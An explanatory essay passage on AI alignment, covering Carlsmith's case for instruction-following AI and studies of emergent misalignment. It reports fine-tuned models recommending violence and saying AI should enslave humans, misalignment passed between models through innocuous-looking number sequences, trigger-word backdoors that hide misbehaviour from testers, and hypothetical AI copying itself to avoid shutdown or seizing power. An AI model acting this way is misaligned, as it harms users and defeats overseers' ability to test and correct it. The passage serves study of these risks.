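The comparison with ants exaggerates the problem for AI that is only somewhat more capable than people, because people can learn new concepts through explanation and ants can't. Conitzer accepts this, and that existing alignment methods may be suited to such AI. But redundancy gives another reason to expect trouble well before AI exceeds us by as much as we exceed ants. People can use "safe" without defining it because the signs of safety normally occur together. For example, a safe pedestrian is uninjured, unafraid, awake and going where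 she wants. If an AI could put everyone on the street into painless hibernation, some of these signs would indicate that she was safe and others that she wasn't, so the concept would no longer be redundantly encoded. An AI that searches for unusual ways to score well is especially likely to find such cases.

### Do an AI's motives have to be human?

Joe Carlsmith argues that designers may not need such an exact match. His essay responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives and that powerful systems with these drives will destroy humanity. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, agrees that the drives may well be strange. He also accepts that an AI that reshaped the whole future around slightly wrong values would probably leave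 almost nothing people care about.

Carlsmith proposes building a different kind of AI, one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its most important motives would be about actions, not long-term results. A person who refuses to lie isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, and may refuse to lie today even if that means telling five lies next week. Similarly, an AI could reject any action that doesn't follow its instructions. Its reasons could be quite unlike a person's, provided it behaved safely in the situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes a person wouldn't.

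He also thinks it matters that language models learn concepts such as "honesty" early in training. Evolution couldn't give people the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. Developers who want an honest AI can start from one that already knows what honesty is.

This makes the task easier, but designers still have to point the AI at the right concept. An AI that refuses to resist being shut down has to judge which of its actions count as resistance, roughly as its designers would. They would want it to count copying itself to another computer before they switch it off, which is a borderline case. Carlsmith concedes that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may look for actions its rules don't cover; for example, one that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. He also concedes that strange motives make behaviour in new situations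 harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI smarter than people. His argument is strongest for AI of intermediate ability with few opportunities to seize power.

### What happens when developers train a model to do harm?

Experiments on language models show how a concept of harm can affect behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests. Each was paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight test questions were harmful,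 compared with none before the fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. The second comparison is more informative because the code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalised from the assistant's apparent intent. If so, it had a concept that covers both slipping a flaw into someone's program and telling them to hurt themselves, as the human concept of malice does.

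Other experiments support this reading. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to do harm in only one area, but general harmfulness is a more stable and efficient solution. To get a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, the researchers had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects, as they explain in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same parts of a network. The researchers used one harmful subject to identify a small set of weights, and removing those weights often reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another subject.

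The models' concept of misalignment may still differ from ours. Experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict them, and most people wouldn't expect a programmer who writes insecure code to praise dictators. Anna Soligo, one of the researchers, said that the concept generalises at a higher level than people would expect.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single general concept is responsible. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the fine-tuning data. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. They also compared the directions that separated harmful answers from harmless ones in the activity of models fine-tuned on different data, using a score that is 1 for identical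 directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more harmful.

Part of the difference came from the form of the data, since rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, changed how much misalignment it produced. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning only strengthens a single concept of harm, though models that learn from data in a similar format could still share a concept. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to form. A few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses.

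In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ considerably in which behaviours had increased. They ran each combination only once, so some differences may be due to chance, but the results should have been more uniform if fine-tuning had flipped a single switch from good to evil.

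Harmful behaviour can also spread between models without any concept that people would recognise. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A person would find nothing harmful in the remaining numbers, but another model trained on them could still become misaligned.

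On either reading, the models' knowledge of harm didn't keep them from doing harm. GPT-4o could presumably recognise dangerous advice before the fine-tuning, since it gave none in answer to the test questions, but it started giving it after being fine-tuned on 6,000 examples about something else. If a general concept of harm was responsible, the fine-tuning made the model worse through that concept. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request, so designers who tested one without that word would see nothing wrong.
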